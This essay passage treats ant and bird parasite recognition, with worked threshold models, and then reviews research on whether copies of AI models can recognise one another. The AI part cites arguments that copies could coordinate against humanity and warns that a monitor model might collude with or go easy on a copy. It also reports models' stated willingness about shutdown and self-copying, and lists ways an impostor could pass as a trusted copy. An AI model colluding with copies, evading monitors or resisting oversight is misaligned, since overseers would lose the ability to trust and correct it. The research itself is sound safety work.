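| *Temnothorax* slave-makers | Partly hidden by a diluted blend; probably stolen in *T. pilagens*; captives taught | A secretion that causes panic; a sting in *T. duloticus* | Attack, flight, and captives that kill pupae | Not measured |
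| *Lasius* queens | Probably stolen from workers | A spray that makes workers kill their own queen | Bite the parasite after she sprays | Not measured; she has to handle host workers before entering |
| Inquiline queens | Hidden in *Acromyrmex insinuator*; probably copied in *Myrmica karavajevi* | Queen-like sounds in *M. karavajevi* | Attack newcomers at first | Thin wax may let the parasite dry out, as suspected in paper wasps |
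| Cuckoo bumblebees | Species pattern copied in some; hidden, then stolen in *B. sylvestris* | Armour, sting, repellents | Mass attack; honey smeared on the intruder | Not measured |
| Rove beetles | Copied by *Platyusa*; stolen by *Sceptobius* | A secretion from *Platyusa* that may calm ants | Attack beetles with the wrong odour | *Sceptobius* dies within about three days without ants |

Chemical weapons seem to matter most while the parasite's odour does not yet match its host's. A *Polyergus* queen uses her repellent before she has the host queen's odour. *Sceptobius*, which matches its colony as closely as a worker does, has lost the defensive gland that *Platyusa*, a poorer match, still has. Among cuckoo bumblebees, researchers found a repellent in the species that match a main host poorly. The *Lasius* queens fit this pattern less well because they enter almost unmolested and still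 spray, though they spray the host queen rather than the workers.

Hosts that learn the parasite's odour may become worse at spotting strangers of their own species. Emery and Tsutsui (2013), in *Recognition in a Social Symbiosis*, suggest that a recognition template broad enough for two species has this effect. *Parasitic ants alter how captive ants recognize nest mates* (2016) gives some support, reporting that ants held captive by *Polyergus breviceps* are less aggressive towards non-nestmates than free-living workers of their own species are.

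Ants that live with a second species can still recognise strangers. Emery and Tsutsui studied two Amazonian ants, *Camponotus femoratus* and *Crematogaster levior*, that share nests without obvious parasitism and have almost no hydrocarbons in common. Both still attacked strangers of their own species. *Cr. levior* was also more aggressive to *Ca. femoratus* from other nests than to those it lived with, so it may have learned its partner's odour separately from its own. A captive among parasites that smell like her own species may find it harder to keep the two odours separate.

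### How strict should a worker be?

If workers attacked more readily, fewer parasites would get in, but more nestmates would get hurt. In 1989 the biologist Kern Reeve published models of how strict an animal should be when it faces this tradeoff. Scharf, Suarez and colleagues (2020) explain in *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* that the problem arises because the cues of desirable and undesirable individuals overlap, so no rule can sort them perfectly.

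In Reeve's models, an animal accepts any individual whose cues differ from its template by less than a cut-off called the acceptance threshold. A stricter threshold makes a worker admit fewer intruders (acceptance errors) but attack more nestmates (rejection errors). The best threshold depends on how often she meets nestmates and intruders and how much harm each error does. Reeve wrote separate versions for guards, which have to judge whoever turns up, and for animals searching for mates. The guard versions fit an ant or bee at the nest entrance.

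An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a worker reduces another insect's odour to a single number, its mismatch with her template. Nestmates' mismatches follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Intruders' mismatches have the same spread around a mean of *m*, so a good mimic has a small *m*. If the worker raises her cut-off slightly, she spares a few more nestmates and admits a few more intruders. The best cut-off, *t*, is where the gain from the one equals the loss from the other:

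*t* = *m*/2 + ln(*B*)/*m*,

where *B* = (nestmate frequency × cost of rejecting a nestmate) / (intruder frequency × cost of accepting an intruder).

The term *m*/2 is the midpoint between the two groups. When *B* is above 1, the other term shifts the cut-off towards tolerance, and the shift is larger when *m* is small. The table assumes that accepting an intruder is 100 times as harmful as rejecting a nestmate.

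| Intruders per 1,000 encounters | *B* | *m* | Best cut-off | Intruders accepted | Nestmates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10 | 3 (poor mimic) | 2.27 | 23% | 1.2% |
| 1 | About 10 | 1 (good mimic) | 2.80 | 96% | 0.3% |
| 10 | About 1 | 3 (poor mimic) | 1.50 | 7% | 7% |
| 10 | About 1 | 1 (good mimic) | 0.50 | 31% | 31% |

### When it pays to let a good mimic in

In the second row, a worker using the best possible cut-off admits nearly every intruder, because a stricter one would make her attack too many nestmates. Count each attack on a nestmate as a loss of 1. Over 1,000 encounters, a worker who accepted everyone would lose 100, all from the single intruder. The best cut-off reduces this to about 35 if the intruder is a poor mimic, but only to about 99 if it is a good one. If she used the poor mimic's cut-off of 2.27 against good mimics, she would lose about 101, slightly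 more than if she accepted everyone. To stop half of the good mimics, she would have to attack 16% of her nestmates, and her losses would exceed 200.

A takeover can harm the colony far more than this. If accepting an intruder did 10,000 times as much harm as rejecting a nestmate, with intruders still at one in 1,000, then under the formula a worker facing good mimics should reject 96% of her nestmates, which no colony could survive. The example assumes that each attack on a nestmate does the same harm regardless of how many came before, which is clearly false at that rate. Reeve's set of models includes one for usurpers and cannibals in which harms do not simply add up.

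A rate of one intruder per 1,000 encounters is also probably much too high for a parasite queen, because workers in a crowded nest touch one another constantly. At one in a million, *B* would be about 100 even with the higher cost, so the worker should again accept almost everyone.

Birds face the same problem with eggs. *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* reports that these warblers rejected most eggs that matched their own poorly, but accepted every egg from another warbler. They did so even before laying, when they had no egg of their own for comparison. One explanation is that unsure birds accept an egg because throwing out their own by mistake would do more harm than raising a parasite. The birds might also have an inborn or remembered template that the other warblers' eggs matched.

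So far the mimic's accuracy has been fixed, but it can evolve as well. Sheehan and Reeve (2020), in *Evolutionarily stable investments in recognition systems explain patterns of discrimination failure*, model a contest between the individual that judges, the "target" that benefits from a correct decision, and the mimic that benefits from a wrong one. Each can invest in making recognition more or less accurate, for instance with a more distinctive odour or a better imitation. At the stable outcome, the probability of a correct decision is

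*p* = *T* / (*T* + *M*),

where *T* is what the target gains from being recognised and *M* is what the mimic gains from being mistaken for it. If the mimic has four times as much to gain, the judge is right only 20% of the time.

The formula does not include what the judge stands to gain, because when she invests more in accuracy, the target invests less, and the two changes cancel out. If the judge has enough at stake, the target stops investing and the formula no longer applies. It is hard to say whether the formula applies to an ant colony, because a takeover ruins both the worker who judges and the nestmates she should have recognised.

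### Do animals behave as the model predicts?

Scharf, Reeve and colleagues found 361 papers citing Reeve's 1989 models. Forty-five of them used a model to make a prediction, and the results agreed with it in 79.5% of cases, partly agreed in 11.4% and disagreed in 9.1%. (These percentages fit a total of 44 papers, not 45.) About three quarters of the tests concerned a guard model in which the harm from errors does not depend on how common each kind of individual is, so the other versions have much less support.

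A threshold can also change with experience. In *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, researchers put a model egg resembling either a robin's or a cowbird's into American robins' nests, then a deep blue egg. The robins threw out the deep blue egg in 18 of 23 nests after a cowbird-like egg, and in 9 of 20 after a robin-like one. Both groups got the same kind of deep blue egg, so the difference came from what the birds had seen before.

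The paper wasp *Polistes biglumis* is an exception. Wasps whose nests contain the parasite *P. atrimandibularis* meet more outsiders, so the model predicts that they should be stricter. Lorenzi found instead that they made more errors of both kinds. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so an increase in both suggests that the wasps had become worse at telling nestmates from outsiders, which in the example would be a smaller *m*. Scharf and colleagues suspect that the parasite interferes with its hosts' recognition, and a template muddled by two species' odours would have that effect.

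Real workers also respond to some differences in odour more than others. *Phenotypic Plasticity of Nest-Mate Recognition Cues in Formica exsecta Ants* describes ants whose aggression varied widely when two individuals differed slightly in their alkenes, but was always high once the difference passed a certain point. Differences in straight-chain alkanes had no effect. These ants seem to have a threshold for alkene differences, but respond inconsistently near it.

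Workers may react less to a missing compound than to an extra one. Nehring, Dani and colleagues (2016), in *Chemical disguise of myrmecophilous cockroaches and its implications for understanding nestmate recognition*, compared two cockroach species that live with different leaf-cutting ants. Ants of both host species were less aggressive toward the cockroach with the lower concentration of surface compounds. This supports the view that workers react to undesirable odours and not to absent ones, but not fully, as Nehring and colleagues claim, because the difference in concentration was not quite statistically significant and the two species could differ in other ways. Army ants also attacked the silverfish that had lost host odour, which is evidence against this view. Still, if workers overlook missing compounds even part of the time, a parasite with little odour can keep the mismatch they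 detect small without resembling any ant.

### An odour that is hard to copy

If a stricter threshold would do a host more harm than good, the host might do better to increase *m*. One way is for colonies to smell less like one another. A parasite that matches the most common odour in the area would then fail in colonies with a rare one, and natural selection would favour rare odours as long as they stayed rare.

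Jongepier and Foitzik (2016), in *Ant recognition cue diversity is higher in the presence of slavemaker ants*, looked for this in *Temnothorax longispinosus*, the main host of the slave-maker *T. americanus*, by comparing six populations with the slave-maker and three without. They kept 110 colonies on the same diet in identical nests for three months, to remove odour differences from food and nest material, and then analysed more than 1,000 workers. Jongepier (2015) gives the full account in *Inter- and Intraspecific Variation in the Host Defence Portfolios of Temnothorax Ants*.

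Of 31 hydrocarbons or unresolved mixtures, nine best predicted how aggressive workers were to ants from other colonies. All nine were methyl-branched, the type that earlier work had linked to recognition. Colonies differed more in these nine where the slave-maker occurred, but nestmates resembled one another equally closely whether or not it was present. Parasitised hosts therefore had more distinctive colony odours, without the extra variation inside the nest that would have made nestmates harder to recognise.

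The result is a correlation, and the three populations without slave-makers all came from the north-east of the range, in Maine, New Hampshire and Quebec. Jongepier and Foitzik argue that differences in climate or genetic diversity would not specifically affect differences between colonies. I would not rule out either explanation on that ground, because nestmates share their hydrocarbons, which can hide genetic variation within a colony while leaving it visible between colonies.

 

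The number of queens could matter in the same way. Colonies at the sites without slave-makers more often had several queens, and blending the odours of several families should bring a colony's odour closer to the population's average. The effect may be small, because extra queens in this species are usually daughters of the colony.

A similar comparison in *Formica fusca*, which Jongepier cites, found more diverse odours in two heavily parasitised Finnish populations than in two British ones with almost no parasites. Again, the populations also differ in ways other than their parasites. A better test would follow the same populations over many years to see whether odours diverge after a slave-maker arrives.

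Diversity in colony odour should work best against a parasite that makes a fixed copy, but it does little against one like *Sceptobius*, which takes its odour from whichever colony it lives in. Slave-making raiders probably fall in between, because they pick up some odour from their captives but enter nests that smell different. Raiding parties can also include captives of the host's own species, and a distinctive colony odour should help defenders recognise them too.

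### Local races between butterfly and ant

Host populations can also change their odour, so that a parasite adapted to hosts in one area matches those in another badly. The best-known example is a large blue butterfly, *Maculinea alcon*. Its caterpillars start life on a plant, then drop to the ground and wait for *Myrmica* ants to carry them to their nest, where workers feed them like brood.

In *A Mosaic of Chemical Coevolution in a Large Blue Butterfly*, Nash and colleagues (2008) compared the caterpillars' surface chemistry with that of two host ants. The closer the match, the more easily the butterfly exploited the ants' colonies. The geographic pattern suggested a continuing arms race with *Myrmica rubra* but not with the other host, *M. ruginodis*.

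One possible explanation for the difference is how much the ants interbreed. Populations of *M. rubra* are genetically distinct, so a change in odour that protects the ants at one site can persist there. Populations of *M. ruginodis* mix freely, so interbreeding with ants from places without the butterfly would keep diluting any local defence. The butterfly may therefore be able to rely on *M. ruginodis* while *M. rubra* is better defended. This explanation is inferred from differences between places, as nobody observed the odours changing over time.

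Slave-makers may show the same pattern. Jongepier cites a comparison of two *T. americanus* populations in which the one that better matched its local host also raided more successfully, but two populations are too few to establish that the match was the reason.

### Holding the intruder or leaving the nest

Recognising a parasite helps a colony only if it then responds effectively. Jongepier and her co-workers tested this in 17 populations of *T. longispinosus* and *T. curvispinosus*, using about 32 colonies from each. They put a live *T. americanus* worker into a nest, sealed the entrance for an hour, and counted the hosts that bit or stung her and those that held her by the legs and antennae. They then watched for six hours to see whether she escaped unharmed or the colony moved out.

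The slave-maker was less likely to escape when more workers held her, but the number that bit or stung her made no difference. A scout that escapes can bring back a raiding party, so holding her is probably the more useful response. *T. curvispinosus* colonies held her more often than *T. longispinosus* colonies did, which may help explain why the slave-maker exploits them less.

Hosts from places with many slave-makers held the intruder less and abandoned the nest more. Flight may be a better choice than stricter guarding when a large raiding party is likely to follow, and a colony still has to recognise an enemy in order to flee from it. Colonies from heavily parasitised populations are also more aggressive to strangers of their own species, so they are not timid in general.

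Two things weaken the result. The decline in holding appeared when the researchers used long-term records of parasite numbers where available, but not when they used only counts from the year of the study. Jongepier also accepts that slave-makers could become common because hosts fail to hold them, rather than the reverse.

Colonies can also put their strictest workers where strangers are most likely to appear. In unpublished work on harvester ants, Sturgis and Gordon found that the groups of workers most likely to meet strangers outside were the most aggressive towards them. Ants that stay inside can then be more tolerant of callows and other nestmates with an unusual odour. But a parasite that gets past the entrance, or enters while the guards are fighting elsewhere, meets these more tolerant workers.

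Some useful defences do not depend on odour. Jongepier and Foitzik rearranged 102 *T. longispinosus* colonies according to how specialised their workers were, and found that colonies of strict specialists grew and reproduced less in a year with slave raids. Workers that can switch tasks are presumably better at rescuing brood when a raid begins.

### Rejecting eggs and young

Hosts that have let a parasite in can still refuse to raise the parasite's offspring. Two *Formica* hosts of *Polyergus breviceps* can reject its eggs, and captive *Temnothorax* workers kill the pupae of a different slave-maker, *T. americanus*. Workers thus have a second chance to detect the parasite when they tend its brood, possibly by different cues from those an adult carries.

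The numbers are clearer for birds. In the egg experiment, robins threw out 21 of 24 cowbird-like eggs but only 2 of 21 robin-like ones. As in the worked example, hosts reject poor matches easily and effectively but rarely reject good ones.

Egg rejection may also explain why some hosts lack later defences. Many birds that reject cuckoo eggs will feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their own, while several species that accept the eggs have evolved to reject the chicks. Jongepier describes the theory of strategy blocking, in which one effective defence makes successful parasites so rare that selection for a second defence is weak. A missing defence therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the host has fallen behind in an arms race.

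The timing of the damage also affects which defences evolve. A bird that raises a cuckoo can breed again, and a colony with a living queen can replace lost brood. A captive *Temnothorax* worker, however, has almost no reproduction left to save, so Jongepier expects selection to act mainly on defences that work before capture.

### Why parasites stay rare

Jongepier puts the number of socially parasitic ant species at 230 out of about 12,500 described, or just under 2%. But a parasite can be common where it occurs. The local prevalence of *T. americanus* ranges from zero to over 60%, and in some populations a host colony is more likely than not to be raided in a given year. So the small number of parasitic species may have a different explanation from the number of parasites in a particular forest.

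The supply of host colonies limits how many slave-maker colonies a forest can support, however good their disguise. A *T. americanus* colony carries out between two and ten successful raids a year, and few of the raided colonies survive. Suppose each slave-maker colony destroys five host colonies a year, and an area has 100 host colonies that can replace ten losses a year. The area could then support only two slave-maker colonies in the long run, even if every raid succeeded. With many more, it would run out of host colonies unless others came from outside.

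Recognition could also limit the number of parasites. In the worked example, a tenfold rise in intruders changes the best policy against a good mimic from admitting 96% to admitting 31%. If hosts adjust this way, through experience or evolution, a parasite would do well while it was rare and worse as it spread. In the robin study's model, hosts also become stricter as the number of parasites rises.

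Evolutionary history could explain why there are few parasitic species. A parasite that depends on one or two hosts can die out with them, and one like *Sceptobius* has little chance of evolving to live independently again. New parasites may also evolve mostly alongside close relatives whose odour and brood care they already share, which would limit the opportunities for new species to arise. The number of living species doesn't show whether parasites rarely evolve or often go extinct.

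The best evidence that host defences limit a parasite also comes from *T. americanus*. Jongepier found that this slave-maker was more common where its presence changed the hosts' aggression more, and that *T. curvispinosus* resisted this manipulation better than *T. longispinosus* did. She concludes that the local environment does not keep the slave-maker out, but that better resistance by *T. curvispinosus* may keep it scarce. However, the slave-maker manipulates its hosts with a gland secretion, so these findings concern resistance to that secretion and provide little evidence about the odour check.

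To show that host recognition limits the number of parasites, researchers would have to change only the parasite's odour. They could coat some newly mated parasite queens with extract from local host colonies and others with extract from distant colonies of the same host, then release the two groups in separate plots with similar numbers of host nests. If recognition is the limit, the locally matched queens should found more colonies, and their plots should still have more parasites several years later. The later count matters because parasites that enter nests more easily might only run out of hosts sooner.

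Adding host colonies to some of the plots would test the ecological explanation. If parasites increased in those plots regardless of which extract the queens had carried, the supply of hosts would be limiting them more than recognition. Both could matter if recognition limits how many queens get in and the number of hosts limits how many of their colonies last.

It would also help to know when parasite queens die. Most could die from predators, drought or failure to find a host nest before any host worker smells them, and a perfect disguise would not save those queens. Surveys of occupied nests miss these deaths, so researchers would need to mark queens as they leave their home nests and follow them until they die or their first brood emerges.

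## Can AI models recognise their own copies?

Some writers on AI risk expect copies of an AI model to work together as closely as ants in a colony. Most of these models are now large language models, which are programs that write text. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A company can run the same weights on many machines at once, and each running instance is a copy. Apart from some randomness in their output, copies differ only in what they have read, such as the conversation and the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt).

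Two copies are therefore more alike than any two ants, but it doesn't follow that either of them can tell.

### Why copies might work together

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers brain emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate human brains closely enough to replace people in almost every job. Emulations would be cheap to copy, and the copies would diverge and interact with one another. Shulman argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He calls these groups superorganisms and compares them to the social insects in the abstract of a talk that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. The superorganisms' internal coordination could make them more likely to override human values, but could also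 help solve global coordination problems.

Later versions of the argument are about AI systems that are not copied from a brain. In *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky assumes that human-level AIs coordinate against humanity and asks how they could win. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster quoted by Luisa Rodriguez, imagines one to five companies that each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs. He concludes that "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything.

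Counting a million copies as one mind assumes that they act together. Identical weights may not give them identical aims, because a copy's aims may depend partly on its system prompt. Two copies pursuing separate tasks may also compete for the same resources. Even if their aims match, a copy can trust another agent on that basis only if it can identify that agent as a copy.

An AI model may be able to assume that it is dealing with a copy of itself if its company runs only one model. It would need evidence if messages also came from people and other companies' models. Copies might behave alike without recognising one another, because the same weights tend to respond in the same way to the same situation, but that would not help them exclude outsiders.

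Recognition already matters when one AI model checks another's work. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) warn that a model used as a monitor might recognise a copy's output and judge it too leniently, or collude with the copy.

Researchers have tested several abilities under the name "self-recognition". A model may recognise text as its own, identify which model it is, or treat a copy as itself, and it may do one without the others.

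### Telling its own text from another model's

The usual test is to show a model a text and ask whether the model wrote it. Another instance wrote the text in an earlier conversation, so an instance that passes has recognised the work of a copy.

In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 could reliably tell its own text from text written by people. This is more like an ant recognising its own species than its own colony. To find its copies, a model would also have to tell its own text from that of other models.

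*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave this harder task to ten models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3, GLM-4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, from prompts for creative writing, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then judged all the texts.

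In one task, each model answered yes or no when asked whether it had written a given text. Only a tenth of the texts were the model's own, so a model that always answered no would be right 90% of the time. Average accuracy was 82.1% for short texts and 72.3% for long ones. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never answered yes, while GLM answered yes for nearly half of the texts.

A score below 90% does not by itself show that a model cannot recognise its own text. A model that labelled half of its own texts and a tenth of all others as its own would be right only 86% of the time, even though it applied that label to its own texts at five times the rate. The F1 score is a fairer measure here. It combines the share of texts labelled as the model's own that were its own with the share of its own texts that it labelled correctly. This hypothetical model would score 42%, and one that labelled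 every text as its own would score 18%. All ten real models scored below 30%, so any recognition they had was weak.

In the other task, the models chose the author from a list of all ten. They were right 10–11% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Only five models ever named themselves as the author of a short text, and only four did so for a long text. For the long texts, 97.7% of the guesses named GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of those texts.

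This skew alone does not explain the low score, because every model wrote the same number of texts and always guessing GPT-4.1 would also be right 10% of the time. But it does limit what the test can show, because a model that hardly ever names six of the ten authors gives little evidence of whether it can recognise them.

Models may also have some ability to recognise their own text but be reluctant to claim it. In one of its explanations, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" because claiming authorship without certainty seemed a bad idea. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained commercial models to suppress self-recognition.

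### Good writing mistaken for its own

St. Amand and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between studies comes from how researchers ask the question. They tested 21 models on summaries, conversations, answers to safety-related questions and computer code. In some tests the model judged a single text. In others it saw two answers to the same request, one from a copy and one from another model, and had to pick the copy's.

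Most models did better with pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 were right at least about 80% of the time in all four kinds of text, while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite often did worse than chance. A pair gives the model more text and lets it compare the two styles directly. It also prevents the model from answering "no" every time, as several of the models Bai tested nearly did.

But a model can also do well with pairs by choosing the better answer. To check for this, St. Amand and colleagues gave models the same pairs and asked which answer was of higher quality. Differences between models in one task accounted for 61–89% of the variation in the other, depending on the kind of text. They also compared the models' scores on Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. For every 100 points by which the judging model outscored its rival, its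 accuracy at recognising its own text rose by about 15 percentage points. Against much stronger rivals, the judge mistook the rival's text for its own more than half the time.

Quality explained only part of the models' accuracy. The researchers used the overall trend to estimate accuracy against a rival with an equal Arena score, and got an average of 60% for pairs and 54% for single texts. The estimates for pairs ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to 78% for Qwen 3.0 80B. However, Arena scores reflect what people like across many tasks. A model may score writing by different standards and simply choose the answer that better fits them, so even these figures may overstate how well models recognise their own text.

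A model may also have information that it doesn't use in its answers. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) gave four small models news summaries written by the models themselves and by people, and recorded their activations, the internal values a model computes as it reads. A simple classifier trained on these activations ranked a model's own summary above a human one at least 98% of the time. But it took a separate program to detect the difference, and the comparison was again with human text.

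### The same weights in another voice

If copies recognise one another by style, a change of style should make recognition harder. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tested this by asking Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to summarise news articles in the voice of various characters. The model then judged the summaries in its ordinary role as an AI assistant.

The model gave a probability of 0.85–0.88 that it had written its own ordinary summaries, and almost zero for human ones. The probability was 0.89 for summaries it had written as a librarian, but only 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate. It was about as high for summaries by a base model, which lacks the training that turns a model into an assistant, as for the model's own ordinary summaries. The model therefore failed to recognise text from a true copy with an unusual system prompt, and misidentified text from a model with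 different weights as its own.

Characters differed in how readily they accepted one another's text. When Llama played a pirate, it claimed the dragon's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.97, but when it played a dragon, it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. Each character was still the most likely to claim its own text.

G. looked for an explanation in the model's uncertainty about the next token as it read. For each character *p*, he compared this uncertainty, or entropy (*H*), when the model read the character's text as an assistant and as the character:

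Δ*H* = *H*<sub>assistant</sub>(text by *p*) − *H*<sub>*p*</sub>(text by *p*).

The assistant was less likely to identify the text as its own when the gap was larger (correlation −0.81). Low uncertainty alone cannot be the cue, because the model also predicted famous passages with low uncertainty and still correctly classified them as not its own.

These results suggest that copies in a mixed population could fail to recognise one another if some write legal letters while others write code or play characters. This may be less of a problem for the stronger models in St. Amand's study, since G. tested only one model and mostly used one-sentence summaries.

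### Markers of a model's own messages

Some models have an internal marker for their own messages that doesn't depend on style. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same short text in a conversation, sometimes as the model's own message and sometimes as a message from the user or the system. The model had not necessarily written the text. Any difference in its response had to come from where the text appeared.

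Of 25 models, 13 represented a text differently when it appeared as their own message, and seven of these could also identify the message as theirs. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the text appeared as its own message and at most 0.07 when the same text appeared elsewhere. When Li and colleagues replaced a few of the internal values that marked a message as the model's own, the edited models stopped identifying their own messages as theirs. Adding this marker to a user's message made them more likely to identify it as theirs.

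Formatting also affects the answer. When Qwen3.8-27B answered without first writing out its reasoning, removing an empty block that the software normally adds to the model's messages cut the probability of "you" from 0.79 to 0.10.

Such a marker would do little to help a copy recognise another copy. It distinguishes the speakers within one conversation, whether or not they share the same weights. A message from another instance would normally arrive as outside input, so it would have the same marker as a message from anyone else.

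The position of the text also helps explain some of St. Amand's results. Accuracy tended to be lower when both candidate answers appeared as the model's own earlier messages. Position then didn't distinguish the two answers, so the model could tell them apart only by content or style.

Claude models sometimes use another cue, apparently checking a word against what they had been about to write. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and then asked the model about it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intentional. This ability is unreliable, and it depends on activations from the same conversation, which a separate copy does not share.

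### Knowing which model it is

A copy could ask another agent what model it is, provided that both can identify themselves correctly. Most models can when asked directly. Bai and colleagues asked each of ten models "Who are you?" ten times. Nine always named the right model family, while GLM called itself Claude half the time.

This knowledge did not help them recognise their own texts. Claude Sonnet 4 could give its family name every time but was poor at identifying which texts it had written. A model's training data may also predate its release, so the model may not know its own name. GPT-5 once rejected its own name in the list of possible authors on the ground that no such model existed yet.

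Persistent questioning can change a model's answer about its identity. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) put questions about identity inside stories, pictures and unrelated tasks, and asked up to three follow-up questions if the model avoided answering. The 16 models directly gave a wrong identity in 0% to 82% of conversations, and MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest rate.

Newer versions often did better. The rate fell from 61% in Kimi-K2.5 to 11% in Kimi-K2.6, and from 74% in Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% in Qwen3.6-Plus. These rates show that questions designed to mislead can get some models to misidentify themselves, but they do not measure how often a model would get its name wrong in ordinary work.

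Even a correct name isn't enough to identify a copy, because models in the same family share a name but have different weights, and different versions may have quite different aims.

### Treating a copy as itself

The argument about coordination also requires that a model act differently when it knows the other agent is a copy. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) examined this by telling models that another deployment was identical to their own, so the models did not have to recognise the copy themselves.

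They started with five openly available models and trained separate versions of each on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" means. One version learned that it was its weights, for example, and another that it was a single running instance. The dialogues contained no preferences or intentions. The researchers then offered each version choices in imaginary situations:

| What the model learned to regard as itself | Says an identical deployment is itself | Accepts shutdown and replacement by an identical deployment | Accepts shutdown and replacement by an unrelated one | Approves an extra copy of itself | Approves an extra copy of an unrelated deployment |
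|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (original models) | Under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% | 0% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Its model family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% | 19% |
| Its goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% | 16% |
| Its preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% | 25% |
| This running instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% | 13% |

The original models almost never regarded an identical deployment as themselves, and they were slightly more willing to hand their work to an unrelated model than to a copy. If other models behave similarly, shared weights are not enough to make copies identify with each other.

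A small amount of training changed this. The result in the first column is unsurprising, because a model that has learned "anything that is that same tensor is you" (a tensor is an array of numbers, here the weights) only has to apply that definition. The results in the other columns are more surprising, because nothing in the training dialogues told the models to accept being shut down in favour of a copy, or to approve extra copies that would not improve the work.

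This willingness to be replaced resembles the self-sacrifice that Shulman expected, but the evidence for it is weak. The models chose between fixed options in imaginary situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. They did not test whether a model would share a secret with a copy, cover up the copy's mistakes or give up anything for it in practice.

Some of the definitions also allow members that are not copies. A model that identifies with its goal should accept any system with the same goal, whatever its weights. Only the definition based on weights includes every copy and excludes every other model. The standard for membership need not match kinship, as in mixed ant colonies.

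Games could show whether a model cooperates with a copy when it has something to lose. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A model might cooperate with a copy because it cares about the copy's points, or because it expects the copy to make the same choice. If *q* is the probability that both choose alike, cooperating earns 3*q* points on average and defecting earns *q* + 5(1 − *q*), so cooperating earns more when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether a player should treat its own choice as evidence in this way.

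Telling a model that it is playing against itself would test only how it responds to that description. To test recognition as well, researchers would have to vary the description and the real opponent separately, so that the model sometimes plays a copy described as a stranger and sometimes a stranger described as a copy. If only the description affected its play, the model would be relying on what it had been told rather than recognising its opponent.

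### How good a membership badge is style?

Most models are poor at recognising a copy by the style of a single text. If half the agents in a population are copies, and a model judges each text with 54% accuracy and is equally likely to wrongly accept a stranger's text or reject a copy's, a text it accepts has a 54% chance of coming from a copy. Ten accepted texts from the same agent would raise the chance that the agent is a copy to 83% if the errors were independent. With the 62% accuracy that St. Amand and colleagues estimated for Claude Opus 4.1, the chance would rise to about 99%.

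The errors are probably not independent, though. An outsider whose style fools the model once is likely to fool it again, and the model may reject a copy with an unusual system prompt every time. More text would help most against outsiders whose style differs slightly but consistently from the model's own.

None of these studies asked one model to imitate another's style and then tested whether the other model's copies accepted the imitation. But an outsider may not need to imitate anything. In St. Amand's tests with pairs, a much stronger model's text often passed as the judge's own just because it was better. Llama also accepted the base model's summaries, although nobody had designed that model to fool it.

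Training can also change what a model accepts as its own. St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim text by Qwen 3.0 30B. When GPT-OSS later ranked answers to 805 instructions, it moved Qwen's answers up by an average of 1.14 places. Like a captured ant, it had learned to accept the wrong group, without any change to Qwen's text.

Deliberate imitation would probably make style an even less reliable way to recognise copies. A model that accepted only its usual style would reject many real copies, as Llama did with a copy of itself that wrote like a pirate. If it accepted enough styles to include those copies, an imitator would not need to be very accurate.

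## Could an outsider pass as a trusted AI copy?

Most models are poor at recognising a copy by its writing, so copies might accept an outsider that writes as they do. The insect cases also suggest several ways an outsider could be accepted without imitating anyone's style.

| Route | Insect case | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | *Platyusa* makes a rough copy of the ants' odour | An outsider writes in the model's usual style |
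| Theft | *Sceptobius* takes wax from live ants | An outsider uses a real agent's credentials |
| Acceptance by default | Workers leave a callow (newly emerged adult) alone | Agents work with any newcomer that finds their channel |
| Framing a member | A *Lasius* queen sprays the host queen, and the workers kill her | An outsider makes a real copy look hostile |
| Redirecting a member | *Formica* pupae grow up in the raiders' nest and work for them | A real copy serves someone else because of its instructions or training |

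These analogies break down in places. *Sceptobius* has to keep grooming ants because the stolen wax wears off, but a stolen password works until someone cancels it, and its owner may never notice the theft. Parasites adapt over generations, while a person or an AI can change a failed approach within minutes. Defenders can move faster too, because a company can give all its copies a new check at once. A copy can also ask an outside service whether a credential is valid, while an ant has only her own senses.

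Human and AI impostors also pose different problems. Some people have authority over an AI agent, so it cannot ignore all humans. A rival AI usually has no such authority, but it can write as fast as a copy and may run the same weights.

### People posing as developers

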